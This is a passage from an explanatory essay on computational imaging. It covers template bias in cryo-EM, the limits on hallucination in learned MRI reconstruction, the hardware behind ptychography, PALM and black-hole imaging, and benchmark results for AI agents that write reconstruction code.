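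*Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints a 2009 demonstration of this danger by Shatsky and colleagues. They aligned each of 1,000 images of pure noise with a photograph of Albert Einstein at the position where the two matched best. When they averaged the aligned images, the result looked like Einstein.

The face appears because the software shifts each noise image to the position where it best matches the face. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 10,000 positions. If each position gives an independent random score with a standard deviation of 1, the best score is typically about 3.9. Every shifted image therefore contains a faint copy of the face with a strength of about 3.9, always in the same place, so averaging preserves it. The rest of the noise has a total strength of about 100 in one image, but averaging 1,000 images reduces it to about 3.2, which is weaker than the face. With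 a real photograph the effect is weaker, because neighboring positions give similar scores.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, proved that the phases of the stripe patterns in the average approach those in the template. Phases determine where the edges in a picture lie, so the face is recognizable even though the patterns may differ in strength. The average squared phase error falls in inverse proportion to the number of images, so collecting more data makes the false face clearer. Splitting the data doesn't expose the mistake either, because aligning both halves to the same photograph produces two similar pictures of Einstein.

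The problem can begin earlier, when software searches the recorded images for particles. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that software using a template can find "particles" in images that contain only noise. The patches resemble the template because the software selects them for that resemblance.

### Other programs and known samples

A second program that doesn't use the template can reveal whether the template biased the image. Another easy check is to start the same program with a deliberately wrong template. If the result follows the wrong template, the data contributed little.

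Independent analyses can agree on a wrong answer if they share faulty data or an expectation about the result. The four teams that imaged M87* worked without seeing one another's results, but they shared such an expectation. Software can have the same problem. If two programs are designed to produce smooth images, both will turn the fence from the sliding-camera example into a gray wall.

A known test sample checks the optics, detector, alignment and software together. The DNA rectangles in the RESI experiments worked well for this because the researchers had set the distance between the binding sites, but the result doesn't prove equal accuracy in a cell. Test samples can also be a poor guide to how well a learned reconstruction method works. A network trained on brain images might fail on a plastic test object and still work well on patients, or it might reproduce the plastic accurately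 and miss a tumor.

### The dispute over an HIV protein

Einstein from noise became central to a scientific dispute in 2013. HIV uses a protein spike on its surface to enter human cells. The spike is the only target for antibodies that neutralize the virus, so vaccine researchers want to know its shape. A cryo-EM study, *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), reported a structure at a resolution of about 11 Å and described the spike as a cage around an empty center.

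Balanov and colleagues trace the open controversy to a 2013 structure in PNAS, which led to four follow-up papers there. The main question was whether the recorded images contained the protein or only noise. Also in 2013, Bartesaghi and colleagues published a competing cryo-EM structure. In their abstract, reproduced on Proteopedia, they reported a resolution of about 6 Å, using the 0.143 threshold, and three helices at the center of the spike instead of a hole.

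Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) reported that two later studies appeared to support the helices. NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer* describes atomic-level structures of the protein that researchers solved independently with X-ray crystallography and cryo-EM. Crystallography doesn't involve picking and aligning noisy pictures of single molecules, so this mistake can't occur with it.

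However, the crystals contained a soluble form of the protein that had already been cut into its final pieces, while the 2012 study had imaged the uncut precursor from the membrane. This difference could in principle explain some of the disagreement between the structures. The new structures made the empty center much less believable, but only a new analysis of the disputed images could show whether they contained any protein.

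### When a network has to be wrong

A network faces a harder problem than a misleading template if two realistic objects produce nearly the same data. Gottschling and colleagues (2025), in *The Troublesome Kernel*, worked out what follows. ("Kernel" is the mathematical name for the null space.) Suppose a network f reconstructs two objects, x and x′, each with an error of at most η. Its two outputs must then be almost as far apart as the objects are:

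‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2η

Suppose a brain image with a small lesion differs by 10 units from the same image without it, but their recordings differ by only 0.1. If the network reconstructs both images to within η = 1, a change of 0.1 in the recording must change its output by at least 8, an 80-fold amplification. If the noise is also about 0.1, the lesion could appear in one scan and vanish from the next. If the two recordings are identical, the network has to return the same image in both cases and will be wrong by at least 5 units in one of them.

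Good performance on just one object can lead to a hallucination. Let x be a healthy brain and d a lesion. The recording of the patient with the lesion is

A(x + d) = Ax + Ad

If Ad is no larger than the noise, the healthy patient's recording can contain noise that happens to equal Ad, making it identical to the sick patient's recording. A network that accurately shows the lesion in the sick patient will then also show it in the healthy one.

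These results apply to any reconstruction method, including compressed sensing. They assume that two realistic objects produce nearly the same measurements, and that the method reconstructs at least one of them accurately. *The Troublesome Kernel* also concludes that hallucinations and instabilities, if they occur, are not rare events, and that standard training may encourage them. But a hospital can't learn from the theorems how many such pairs exist among, say, knee scans at fourfold acceleration, because that depends on the scanner and the patients.

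*On Hallucinations* turns the result into a limit that researchers can estimate. The limit is D/2, where D is the distance between the two most different realistic objects that fit a recording. Every method will be wrong by at least D/2 for one of these objects. A method that fits the data and gives nearly the same answer each time will also hallucinate some details of any size up to D/2. Researchers can lower the limit only by changing the measurement or finding good reason to exclude some of the objects.

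A network could keep its error at D/2 for both of the two most different objects by returning their average. But averaging an image of a brain with a cyst and an image of one without produces a faint cyst, which neither patient has. The paper tested a U-Net on nearly 1,700 pairs of brain scans that differed in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space. The errors were of the same order as the limit, and the network typically returned a ventricle that matched neither version.

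### Do physics, uncertainty maps and narrow use help?

Developers can respond to these results in three main ways: by making the network compare its image with the data, having it estimate its uncertainty, and restricting it to one kind of scan.

Comparing an image with the data limits what a network can invent, as the 2ε argument shows, but it can't remove false details that the data would barely record. Unrolled networks, which make this comparison, were among the finalists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, and some finalists' images still contained false vessels. Making a network less sensitive to noise doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On Hallucinations* proves that a network that is too stable must also hallucinate, because it produces the same image for objects it should distinguish.

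The paper also quotes a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a version of the Siemens software. In 95.7% of the accelerated scans, image quality was at least as good as in the standard scans. But 84.8% contained new artifacts, often in the brainstem and deep gray matter, and the hippocampus and cerebellum were less clearly outlined. Many of these artifacts may have been harmless, but in two patients they looked like possible lesions.

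Uncertainty maps usually come from computing many images that fit the same data and marking where they differ. The map is useful if the prior covers all realistic possibilities, but if the prior leaves some out, the images can agree and all be wrong. In the three-pixel example, an algorithm that had learned the averaging rule to within 0.1 would return a middle pixel of about 3 every time, with very small uncertainty, even when the true value was 0.

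A test with satellite images shows that disagreement among computed images can be misleading too. The researchers changed a detail on the ground in a way that barely affected the coarse recording, then had a diffusion model produce 11 sharp versions. These could differ from one another and still all differ from the altered scene. An uncertainty map would have helped by marking the area as doubtful, but its range of possibilities would not have included the truth.

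Restricting a network to one use helps if it rules out some of the objects that fit the data. It also makes proper testing possible. For example, the study of 170 knee patients supports using accelerated scans for common knee injuries, but provides no evidence about their use for rare bone tumors.

### An object unlike the training data

A network can sometimes correctly reconstruct kinds of objects that were missing from its training data. In *On Hallucinations*, researchers trained a network to sharpen small pictures of handwritten digits, using examples that included no 1s, 3s or 4s. Without noise, it made no visible hallucinations in 100 test images, including those of the missing digits. No two digit images in the collection had the same low-resolution version, so each small picture determined the sharp one. When the researchers trained the network with noisy data, it produced false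 digits, and more of them at the higher noise level.

The danger is greatest when an object is unfamiliar and barely appears in the data. The researchers tested this with brain scans. They took a real abnormality from one scan, kept only the part that an eightfold-accelerated scan wouldn't record, and blended it into another scan. A cyst near the center of the brain still looked realistic, but the U-Net returned almost the same image with the cyst as without it, so a patient with such a cyst would appear healthy.

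The scan did record part of a larger mass, so a method that fits the data couldn't invent or remove the whole mass. For simplicity, the researchers simulated a single coil, and the many coils of a real scanner would record more of both abnormalities. Even so, this is a practical way to test a planned scan, because it shows, before any patient depends on the scan, which abnormalities it could miss.

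In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to mislead whoever uses the image. In their CT example, a network that sharpened a low-resolution scan added two loops of bowel and some spots that looked like plaque. Nothing about the image seemed wrong until they compared it with one made from the complete data. By contrast, a conventional method leaves obvious streaks when it lacks data from some angles. Granstedt and colleagues point out that an AI system could make fewer serious errors than the conventional method and still harm more patients, because doctors would catch fewer of them.

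They also say that hallucinations "must be expected" when a network converts one kind of scan into another for a patient whose disease was missing from its training data. Hallucinations are also likely in learned reconstruction whenever the scan barely records the disease.

Rare findings need confirmation even if the network seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a lesion occurs in 1 of every 1,000 patients, and the network always shows it but also draws a false one in 1% of healthy patients. A thousand scans will then show one real lesion and about ten false ones, so a lesion in the image is real only about 9% of the time. Checking every lesion that appears in an image would catch the false ones but miss any real ones that a network erased. To find those, the hospital would have to repeat some scans that looked normal.

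### When to repeat the measurement and when to change instruments

If the only doubt is random noise, collecting more data of the same kind is enough. The same device can also often record measurements it skipped, if the doubtful feature depends on them. In the Deep Resolve evaluation, the examinations of the two patients with possible lesions included other types of MRI scan, among them high-resolution 3D images. These showed no lesions, so neither patient needed a scan on another machine.

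The same applies outside medicine. A microscopist who suspects a grid artifact in a ptychographic image can repeat the scan along a spiral. Astronomers had no other instrument that could resolve the ring around M87*, so they observed it again with a different arrangement of dishes.

Researchers need a different instrument when every practical way of using the first one hides the detail, or when they suspect an error in the device itself, such as an unknown distortion that affects every recording. If the sample changes during preparation, they also have to prepare it another way.

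Sometimes collecting enough data to check an image would take too long. To check a suspicious 1-millimeter spot in a sharpened image, the 0.05-tesla scanner would have to measure 1-millimeter blocks of tissue directly instead of its usual 3-millimeter ones. Each smaller block gives 1/27 of the signal, so matching the original signal-to-noise ratio would take 27², or 729, repetitions. No patient can lie still for that long, so the doctor would have to send the patient to a stronger scanner.

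## The hardware and the years behind each method

Learned MRI is the only one of the four methods that clearly got most of its gain from a better algorithm. The other three also needed parts that didn't exist when researchers first proposed each method, or that nobody had yet put into the right instrument.

The table shows how long those three took. Routine use has no exact starting date, so that column gives the nearest evidence.

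| Method | First proposal | First working image | Routine use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptychography | 1969 | 2007, with X-rays | By 2018 with light and X-rays | An idea and computing power, then a detector for electrons |
| Single-molecule localization | 1995 | 2006 | After 2007, when Zeiss licensed PALM | A switchable protein |
| Black hole imaging | 2000 | 2019 | Not yet | Recorders, telescopes and money |

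A few researchers made ptychographic images before 2007, mostly of crystals, using the older direct calculation. The 2007 image was the breakthrough for the iterative method most people use now.

### Ptychography: a late algorithm and a late detector

Miao (2025), in *Computational microscopy with coherent diffractive imaging and ptychography*, writes that the method was used sporadically in the 38 years after Hoppe proposed it. One serious obstacle was the amount of data. The direct calculation of 1992 required small steps between beam positions. A scan with 10,000 positions spaced nine pixels apart would have needed 81 times as many, and a detector of 128 by 128 pixels would then have produced about 13 billion readings, an amount that is manageable today.

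The iterative algorithm of 2004 removed most of this burden, and its main ideas were decades old. As Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault recount, Ralph Gerchberg and Owen Saxton were recovering phases iteratively in 1972, and James Fienup published an improved method in 1978. Hoppe suggested in 1982 that new ways of handling the data might appeal to "lovers of computers". A small scan of 10 by 10 positions gives only 1.6 million readings, which a good computer of the early 1990s could probably have handled. So at least a decade of the delay was probably because no one had yet combined two known ideas.

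X-ray ptychography also needed a source of X-rays whose waves stay in step, which newer synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators) provided. In 1999 researchers computed an image of an isolated sample from its X-ray diffraction pattern. That experiment needed much the same equipment as ptychography, so the hardware was probably good enough eight years before the 2007 image.

A broad patent on iterative ptychography, which Faulkner and Rodenburg filed in 2004, caused a different kind of delay. Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault wrote in 2021 that its current owner's efforts to protect it had discouraged people from sharing software. They expected the coverage to end in 2026.

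Electron microscopists waited longer, largely for a detector that could record both the bright center and the faint edges of a diffraction pattern. According to Jiang and colleagues, a CCD, the type of chip in older digital cameras, fills up after about 20 electrons per pixel if the electrons hit it directly.

*High Dynamic Range Pixel Array Detector for Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy* (Tate, Purohit and colleagues, 2015) describes the detector that solved this problem. It has only 128 by 128 pixels, but each one has its own counting circuit. Incoming electrons build up charge in the pixel. Whenever the charge reaches a set level, the circuit removes a fixed amount and adds one to a counter, so the pixel never fills up. Each removal accounts for about 14 electrons at 100 keV, and the circuit can make 2 million removals per second. A pixel can therefore count about 28,000 electrons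 in a millisecond, and it can also detect a single electron.

The detector records up to 1,100 patterns per second, so a scan of 256 by 256 positions takes about a minute. At 10 patterns per second it would take nearly two hours, and the sample would drift much farther. *Very-High Dynamic Range, 10,000 frames/second Pixel Array Detector for Electron Microscopy* (2021) describes a successor that could do the same scan in about 7 seconds.

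The Cornell team that built the first version of this detector originally designed its chip and sensor for X-rays, and the papers the team cites on that design go back to 2004. The team then found that the same design worked with electrons. The detector may therefore have taken so long partly because no one had tried the design in an electron microscope.

Jiang and colleagues needed both the detector's complete patterns and the ptychography algorithm to reach a resolution of 0.39 Å in molybdenum disulfide, so it makes little sense to credit most of the gain to either the detector or the algorithm. When they gave the algorithm only the bright central disc of each pattern, which is mostly what earlier experiments had used, the image was about as sharp as a conventional one. When they processed the complete patterns by conventional methods, the resolution was no better than 0.98 Å.

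Fourier ptychography is a better example of a gain from software, because the 2013 microscope combined two existing kinds of hardware, a cheap lens and an array of LEDs.

### How Betzig and Hess built the first PALM microscope

The hard part of localization was making neighboring molecules light up separately. The algorithm was easier, because researchers had been finding the centers of blurred spots since the 1980s.

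*Single Molecules, Cells, and Super-Resolution Optics*, Betzig's Nobel lecture (2014), explains why his 1995 proposal made little progress for a decade. He had realized that a microscope could locate each molecule in a crowd if the molecules differed in any way, such as color. But a resolution of 20 nanometers requires a molecule about every 10 nanometers, which puts about 500 of them within one blurred spot. The microscope would have to pick out one while the other 499 stayed dark, and Betzig knew of no practical way to do this. He had already quit his job at Bell Labs, and he eventually went to work for his father's machine tool company. In 1999 another group, working at very low temperature, used color to separate only seven molecules in one spot.

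The missing part was a protein that experimenters could switch on with light. In 1996 Steven Boxer's group noticed that ultraviolet light made a fluorescent protein from jellyfish respond more strongly to blue light, but the effect was weak. Around 2000 George Patterson, in Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz's laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began altering the protein to strengthen the effect. He wanted to follow proteins as they moved around a cell, not to make sharper images.

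Betzig and Harald Hess, a friend from Bell Labs, learned about these proteins in 2005, when they visited a microscopist in Florida. They realized at the airport on the way home that the proteins were what the 1995 idea had lacked. Both were unemployed, and they thought a grant or venture capital would take too long. So they took Hess's old Bell Labs equipment out of storage, put in $25,000 each, and started work in Hess's living room in La Jolla, California.

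They had a prototype in two months, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *2024 Fact Sheet Harald Hess* (2024). They bought some of the parts on eBay, and Hess said in an interview on the public radio station KUNR (2014) that the instrument probably cost less than a new kitchen. They then moved it to a darkroom in Lippincott-Schwartz's laboratory, where Patterson grew the cells and tested different proteins. Betzig says they went from the idea to the data for their 2006 paper in six months.

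This is the fastest of the four cases, but the $50,000 doesn't include the equipment from Bell Labs, the NIH laboratory or the years of work on the proteins. A team starting with nothing would have needed much more.

The choice of protein also had a large effect on the images. If one lit molecule sits among 499 "dark" ones, and each dark one glows even 1% as brightly, the dark ones together give off five times as much light as the lit one. Betzig shows maps of the structures that anchor a cell to a surface, made with two proteins. Patterson's protein had fairly poor contrast between on and off and gave a blurry map, while a protein called Eos had much better contrast and gave a sharper one.

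Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize with Betzig, had to wait mainly for money. His method, STED, uses a second laser beam to keep molecules around the edge of the first beam from glowing. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* reports that Hell and a colleague described it in 1994, but Hell had no laboratory and his first few funding applications failed. In 1998 he won a grant and a position in Germany, and the first results came about a year later.

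### The Event Horizon Telescope: clocks, recorders and ALMA

In the 1970s the physicist James Bardeen calculated what a black hole would look like in front of a bright background. *Galactic Center Research* (2012) quotes him as adding that "there seems to be no hope of observing this effect".

The idea of trying anyway came partly by luck. Falcke (2022), in *The road towards imaging a black hole*, recounts that in the early 1990s he worked out the apparent size of the event horizon of Sagittarius A*, the boundary from which light can't escape. It came to about 9 µas, far too small for an array the size of the Earth, which can resolve about 25 µas. Around 1995 he was looking for another paper in a book when he came across Bardeen's. It made him realize that the black hole's gravity bends light and makes the dark region look larger. For a black hole of mass M that doesn't rotate, the two diameters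 are

horizon = 4GM/c²

shadow = 2√27 GM/c² ≈ 10.4 GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The shadow is 2.6 times as wide as the horizon, which raises 9 µas to about 24 and brings it nearly within reach. The mathematician David Hilbert had worked out this bending of light in 1916.

Falcke, Melia and Agol (2000), in *Viewing the Shadow of the Black Hole at the Galactic Center*, simulated the image and estimated that the observing techniques might take about ten years to develop. The decisive observations came 17 years later, and most of that time went into equipment. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (2019) gives the signal-to-noise ratio for a pair of telescopes, written here in simpler notation:

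S/N = η · S · √(2BT) / √(N₁N₂)

S is the strength of the source, B is the range of radio frequencies that the telescopes record, and T is the averaging time. N₁ and N₂ are the noise levels of the two telescopes, and η is a small loss from digitizing the signal. Rapid changes in the atmosphere usually limit T to about 10 seconds, so astronomers had to record a wider range of frequencies or use more sensitive telescopes.

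They also needed very steady clocks. Each site used a hydrogen maser, a type of atomic clock that typically drifts by about 0.15 picoseconds in 10 seconds, or 3% of a cycle of the 1.3-millimeter wave. Astronomers could buy these clocks, so they weren't the main cause of delay.

Recorders took longer to develop. Matthews, Crew and colleagues (2017), in *The ALMA Phasing System*, attribute the mixed results of early experiments at this wavelength to analog equipment that could record only a narrow range of frequencies. Digital electronics and hard drives widened that range. In 2007 three telescopes, each recording 4 gigabits per second, detected structure about the size of the event horizon in Sagittarius A*. By 2017 the rate was 32 gigabits per second, an eightfold increase that improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The rate doubled to 64 gigabits per second in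 2018, when a full system wrote to 128 hard drives at once.

According to *Imaging an Event Horizon* (2009), astronomers still needed better receivers, clocks and recorders, new telescope sites, and a way to make an array of dishes work as a single telescope. The paper states that there were "no insurmountable challenges" ahead. From then on, the remaining work was mainly to pay for, build and install these things. *Enabling Discoveries* (2020), a history of instrument grants from the US National Science Foundation, includes a grant that paid for faster recorders.

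The largest single gain came from ALMA, an array of 66 dishes in Chile. Combining the signals from about 37 of the larger dishes is equivalent to adding one dish 70 meters wide. ALMA's noise level is 74 in the collaboration's units, compared with 4,700 for APEX, a single dish nearby. Using ALMA instead of APEX in a pair of telescopes therefore improves the pair's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(4,700/74), or about eight. To get the same gain from faster recorders, astronomers would have needed to record 64 times as much data.

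To make this possible, Matthews and colleagues installed a hydrogen maser, eight new circuit cards, four recorders and equipment to send the data over 30 kilometers of optical fiber. ALMA's designers had left spare card slots and extra power in its central processor. The combined array made its first scientific observations in April 2017, the same month the telescopes recorded the data for the M87* image.

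New algorithms made that image more convincing, but CLEAN, which dates from the 1970s, also recovered the ring. The new algorithms would have been much less likely to recover it without ALMA and the fast recorders, because they would have had far fewer usable measurements.

### Learned MRI: existing scanners and missing data

Learned MRI is the best example of a software-defined instrument, because hospitals already had the scanners and the arrays of receiver coils. To train the networks, researchers also needed graphics processors, chips originally developed for video games, and raw scan data, which few research groups had before the fastMRI data appeared in 2018. Scanners had been producing raw data for decades, so collecting it earlier would have required cooperation and storage, but no new kind of scanner.

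The 0.05-tesla scanner is an exception, because it needed new hardware as well as neural networks.

### Direct electron detectors and the laser phase plate

Even with advanced software, cryo-electron microscopy can depend heavily on new parts. Microscopists first recorded electrons on film, which they had to develop. Later they used digital cameras behind a screen that turned electrons into light. As Tate and colleagues explain, electrons and light scattered in the screen and blurred the picture.

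Direct electron detectors avoid this blurring because the electrons hit the sensor itself. Tate and colleagues cite work on the newer sensors from 1998 onward and a 2014 comparison of commercial models, so development took well over a decade. Berkeley Lab's *New Electron Microscopy Tech Breaks Into the Elusive Realm of Small Molecules* (2026) credits advances led by its scientist Peter Denes with bringing atomic-level resolution to some samples in the 2010s. The laboratory is praising its own staff, but better algorithms had little chance of recovering fine detail that the old cameras had blurred until it was weaker than the noise.

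Small proteins remained difficult to image because they barely affect the electron beam. Most of the wave passes straight through, and the small part that scatters is about 90° out of phase with the rest. Suppose the unscattered wave has an amplitude of 1 and the scattered wave 0.1. When they are 90° out of phase, their combined intensity is 1² + 0.1², or 1.01, which is 1% brighter than the background. If a device shifts the unscattered wave by 90° so that the two are in phase, the intensity becomes (1 + 0.1)², or 1.21, which is 21% brighter.

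Frits Zernike came up with the idea of a phase plate for light microscopes in 1930, and by the early 1940s scientists were considering a version for electrons. The versions they tried weakened the beam too much, made the image unstable or lowered the resolution. Microscopists instead defocused the beam to get some contrast, but this lost some signal.

In 2010 Robert Glaeser and Holger Müller at Berkeley proposed using a laser beam as the phase plate. Building a strong enough laser took ten years. The light bounces between two mirrors more than 10,000 times and reaches a power of 75 kilowatts in a spot a few micrometers wide. The team first tested it on an older microscope. They then needed a custom one, which Thermo Fisher built with funding from the research organization Biohub. The complete system was ready in 2025.

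*Laser phase plate improves structure determination of small proteins by cryo-EM* (Petrov, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the laser improved the reconstruction of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. In Biohub's *Microscope Breakthrough Will Open Unprecedented View into Our Cells*, Zhang describes the improvement as strong for hemoglobin and very small for aldolase, an easier protein. The researchers used standard reconstruction procedures, so the gain came from the laser and not from new software.

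Hemoglobin is near the lower size limit of current microscopes. Cryo-EM becomes very difficult for proteins of around 70 kilodaltons, or about 70,000 times the mass of a hydrogen atom, and about 90% of human proteins are smaller than that. The team hopes to reach about 17 kilodaltons by focusing the beam properly, which could double the signal-to-noise ratio. There is one prototype so far, and Müller says it takes extra training to use.

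### Delays that more intelligence could have shortened

The most avoidable delays came when the necessary ideas or tools already existed but nobody had combined them. Someone who knew both ptychography and Fienup's work could probably have developed the iterative method in the early 1990s. Someone who had read Bardeen and knew what resolution radio telescopes could reach could have predicted the visible shadow of Sagittarius A* before 1995. The switchable protein may have existed for several years before Betzig and Hess heard of it, and Betzig had stopped reading scientific papers for a decade.

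Without these lost years, the images would not necessarily have come earlier by the same number of years. Even if Falcke had found Bardeen's paper in 1985, the telescopes would still have lacked fast digital recorders, and ALMA had not been built. Localization could perhaps have come a few years earlier, but not in 1995, because nobody had a suitable protein then. Four groups published localization methods in 2006, which suggests that others would soon have succeeded even without Betzig and Hess.

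An earlier idea can still speed up hardware if designers hear of it in time. In 2000, Falcke and his co-authors urged the planners of new telescopes to allow for this kind of observation. Such planning can help a lot. ALMA's processor had spare slots, and adding the same connections to a finished instrument with no room for them would have been much harder.

Better judgment could also have shortened some waits for money. Hell's STED proposal was sound in 1994, and a funder who recognized that could have saved about four years. A better argument would have helped the Event Horizon Telescope less, because it needed expensive equipment at several remote sites.

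The laser phase plate is probably the hardest to speed up. Better simulations might have ruled out some designs before anyone built them, but the team still had to make the mirrors, keep an extremely intense beam stable and wait for a custom microscope. Even if more intelligence had halved the ten years spent on the laser, the microscopists would still have waited five years for a physical part.

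## What AI agents can do in building and running these methods

Some of these methods took longer to develop because nobody had combined existing tools. An AI agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the result and try again, so it could test many such combinations with little effort. Agents are already good at coding and tuning known reconstruction algorithms, but they are less reliable at describing a particular instrument correctly and at judging whether an image is right.

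The broadest evidence comes from Imaging-101, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. They built each of its 57 tasks from a published paper with open code, and two experts checked each one. They then tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three ways:

- **Planning:** The model reads a description of the experiment and writes a plan, which two experts accept or reject.
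- **Individual functions:** The model gets a correct plan and writes the separate pieces of code, which must pass numerical tests.
- **End to end:** The model gets the description and the raw data, writes the whole program, and has up to five rounds to fix it. To pass, the image must be nearly as accurate as the one from the reference program.

The table gives the average results of the seven models in the first two tests.

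| Step | Plans that experts accepted | Code that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 68% | 69% |
| Forward model | 76% | 45% |
| Solver | 88% | 31% |

The models usually named a suitable solver but often failed to code it. The second column counts a step as failed if any of its functions is wrong. About 70% of the individual solver functions passed.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the end-to-end test, completing 17 of the 57 tasks (29.8%). GPT-5.4 completed 11, and the two weakest models completed 4 each. Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could install software and debug freely on a full computer. It completed 32 (56.1%), so an agent's working conditions probably matter a great deal.

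These tasks are easier than starting with a new instrument, because their descriptions include hints about the method. The solutions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But the published results don't cover stronger models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current agents would probably score higher.

### Modeling the physics

One Imaging-101 task is to reconstruct a scene hidden around a corner. A laser pulse hits a visible wall, scatters toward the hidden objects and returns to the wall, and a detector times the returning light. The standard algorithm expects a wave whose strength falls as 1/r, where r is the distance from the wall to the object. But the detector records intensity, which falls as 1/r⁴ because the light spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The program therefore has to convert the recorded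 intensity τ before it runs the algorithm:

Ψ = √(τ · t²)

Here t is the arrival time, which is proportional to r. Multiplying by t² changes the falloff from 1/r⁴ to 1/r², and taking the square root changes it to 1/r.

Suppose two identical objects are 1 and 2 meters from the wall. If the detector records an intensity of 1 from the nearer object, it records 1/16 from the farther one. The conversion turns these readings into 1 and 1/2. Without it, the farther object's signal is eight times too weak relative to the nearer one's.

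None of the seven models planned the conversion correctly. Two left it out, three multiplied by the wrong power of t, and two omitted the square root. One plan justified its omission with the false claim that a later step makes the correction. A program with this mistake runs normally and returns a plausible image, so nothing warns the user that the image is wrong.

The most common cause of failure in the function tests, at 42%, was code that was consistent with itself but used a different sign, scale or normalization from the reference. In one MRI task, every model left out a division that corrects for the uneven sensitivity of the receiver coils, which made some parts of the image too bright and others too dark. Claude Opus 4.6 made this mistake in 47 of 50 repeated runs. Chen and colleagues suggest giving agents a library of tested code for sign, scale and normalization conventions. That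 should help with known types of instrument, but a new instrument may have conventions that nobody has written down.

The physics also took the most human effort in a study of CT. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write all the code for comparing 26 reconstruction methods. The hardest part was converting data from a scanner that moves in a spiral around the patient into data for flat slices, which took many supervised attempts and more of the researchers' time than all 26 methods together.

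### Writing and tuning the solver

Agents can fix an error much more easily if it causes an obvious failure. In an Imaging-101 task with CT data from only 30 angles, the agent's first programs failed with mismatched array sizes and large image errors. The agent used these failures to correct both the forward model and the solver, and passed in the fifth round.

An agent can also consider the right method and reject it. For Fourier ptychography, four of the seven models planned to use a general-purpose optimizer instead of the specialized algorithm. Some of these plans named the specialized algorithm but rejected it, in one case as "overkill".

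Once the CT geometry worked, the agent that Maier and colleagues used was very fast. It got 13 of the 26 methods running in two days. The whole comparison took about 1,100 runs and 134 hours of GPU time, while the researchers estimate that their own work on the solvers came to a matter of hours. They scored each method with

score = max(0, 1 − E/E₀)

where E is the root-mean-square error of the image and E₀ is the error of filtered back-projection, the standard quick method, on the same data. A score of 0.9 means that the method removed 90% of that error.

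The agent also combined parts of the 26 methods into a much smaller solver for each of two problems. For noisy low-dose scans, its solver scored 0.32 with 969 adjustable parameters, while the best method scored 0.38 with about 233,000. For simulated breast scans with few viewing angles, its solver scored 0.62 with 195 parameters, while the best method scored 0.89.

However, the idea of combining the methods came from the researchers, and the agent proposed no new principle of reconstruction. On the breast data, the agent stalled at a score of about 0.50 during its first 20 attempts and improved further only after a person began suggesting directions it hadn't tried.

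An agent that tunes a solver to one score can also choose the wrong solver for real use. The breast data contained no noise. When the researchers added noise of 1–2% where the X-rays passed through the most tissue, the best method's score fell from 0.89 to 0. The score of another method, which keeps comparing its image with the recorded data, rose from 0.72 to 0.93. Scores can rise with noise because filtered back-projection gets worse. Retraining the failed method on noisy data raised its score to 0.96, again the highest. The agent would therefore have needed realistic data from the start, which required someone to think of including noise.

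*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mix of speed and limited originality. At least one of its four agents improved on the best published model in each of 20 scientific benchmarks, mostly through routine tuning.

One benchmark task was to sharpen images from a confocal microscope, scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A gain of 10 decibels in PSNR means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the PSNR from the published model's 29.03 decibels to 29.30. With extra instructions that pushed the agent toward bolder ideas, Claude reached 29.86 decibels, which corresponds to about 17% less squared error than the published model.

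### Choosing the prior

A regularizer is a good target for automated search because it is usually a short piece of code that a computer can swap and test. *Autonomous Algorithm Discovery for Ptychography via Evolutionary LLM Reasoning* (Yin, Du and colleagues, March 2026) presents Ptychi-Evolve, a system that searches for regularizers this way.

The system gives OpenAI's o3 model a description of the sample and its likely artifacts, the scores of earlier attempts, and relevant papers from a web search. The model then writes a regularizer. The system checks that the code is safe, runs it inside a standard ptychography program, scores the image, and adds the score to the history for the next attempt. If the code crashes, the model can try to repair it up to twice.

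The first five to ten attempts are usually all new designs. After that, the system can also prompt the language model to adjust the settings of a good regularizer, change part of its method, or combine two regularizers. To combine two, the language model reads both and chooses which parts belong together, whereas a traditional evolutionary search combines pieces of code at random.

The researchers tried this on three sets of data. The gains in the table compare the best regularizer with a reconstruction that used none.

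| Data | Regularizers tried | Gain in structural similarity | Gain in PSNR | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip, real X-ray data | 100 | 0.26 | 8.3 dB | 16.5 hours |
| Two-layer sample, simulated X-ray data | 97 | 0.18 | 8.0 dB | 10.5 hours |
| Apoferritin, a protein, simulated low-dose electron data | 147 | 0.12 | 3.2 dB | 29.5 hours |

A gain of 8.3 decibels means that the mean squared error fell by a factor of almost seven. The comparison had no regularizer, so these figures don't show that the language model did better than an expert would have, or even better than a simple smoothness penalty. Yin and colleagues also measured the gains on the same data that guided the search. They expect to need a new search for each kind of sample or imaging condition.

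The chip result needs the most caution because nobody had a true image of the chip. The reference was another reconstruction that had run for 10,000 iterations. After 3,000 iterations, the similarity to this reference was 0.79 with the new regularizer and 0.52 without it, but the reconstruction without it gradually caught up when it ran longer. The regularizer may therefore mainly save computing time, although each of its iterations takes more computation. If the reference contains an error, a regularizer that reproduces the error gets a better score.

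The model combined mostly familiar components in new ways. For the two-layer sample, the main problem was leakage between the layers. An early regularizer penalized edges at the same place in both layers, and a later one penalized overall similarity between the layers. The score jumped at around the 69th attempt, when the model first combined the two regularizers.

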